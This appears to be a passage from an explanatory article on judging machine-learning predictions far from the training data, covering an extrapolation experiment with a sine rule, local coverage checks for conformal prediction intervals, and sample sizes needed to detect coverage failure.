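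The sine repeats whenever u increases by 2π, or about 6.28, so a test point with u = 10 has the same value as one with u = 3.72, which is inside the training range. A formula search found the exact rule from the training data. Given that rule, the training range already contained the answers for 56.3 percent of the test points.

On average, the distance measure ranked the test points backwards. Points with answers inside the training range averaged 1.16 units from the nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for points with answers outside it. The six networks also disagreed more on the points with answers inside the range.

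The direction of this ranking depends on how far the test extends. The closest test points, at distances of 2.2 to 2.7, have no answers in the training range, but the farthest, at 3.68 to 4, do. If the test had stopped at 3.68, distance would have been uninformative rather than misleading.

The alarms were also justified for the networks. The ensemble's typical error was 4.43 on the points that the exact rule could settle and 4.21 on the others, so a user should have distrusted the networks' predictions for both groups. The experiment shows that the correct answer for a distant input can be known, but it doesn't show that a network will find it.

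The conditions strongly favoured the formula search, because the data had essentially no noise and the search could use the sine function. When the researchers removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula without any warning, although its poor fit to the training data could have revealed the problem. Most working systems have noisier data and no such simple rule, so an input's distance from the training data remains a reasonable warning that a network may fail.

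### What a user can check

A user can sort test cases by the density of training data around them and report the error, coverage and interval width for each group. For the bell-curve example above, with 10,000 test days, the results would be:

| Test days | Number | Typical error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1.2 mm | 90% | ±1.7 mm |
| Denser 99 percent | 9,900 | 1.0 mm | 90.7% | ±1.7 mm |
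| Sparsest 1 percent | 100 | 6.6 mm | 20% | ±1.7 mm |

The first row looks fine, but the last shows that the intervals do not widen where the errors grow. They would have to be about ±11 mm there. The table should include interval width because an infinitely wide interval always has perfect coverage.

The groups must be small enough to isolate the extremes. *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (2025), for example, checks local coverage only on ranges that hold at least 5 percent of the data. If such a range combined the sparsest 1 percent of days with 4 percent that were ordinary, its coverage would be 77 percent, which looks much less serious than the 20 percent coverage on the sparsest days alone.

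*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates coverage as a function of the input rather than for fixed groups, and reports overcoverage and undercoverage separately. But *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) warns that learning this function can be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes.

A few cases are enough to detect a severe failure of coverage. If the true coverage were 90 percent, intervals would contain five or fewer of ten independent outcomes only about 0.2 percent of the time. Distinguishing 80 percent coverage from 90 percent takes 100 or more cases, each from a separate event, because the standard error is still 3 to 4 percentage points with 100 cases.

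Users can only approximate the test for inputs more extreme than any on record. They can withhold the most extreme recorded events from both training and calibration, then measure the intervals' coverage on those events. Sun and colleagues similarly withheld strong cyclones from training.
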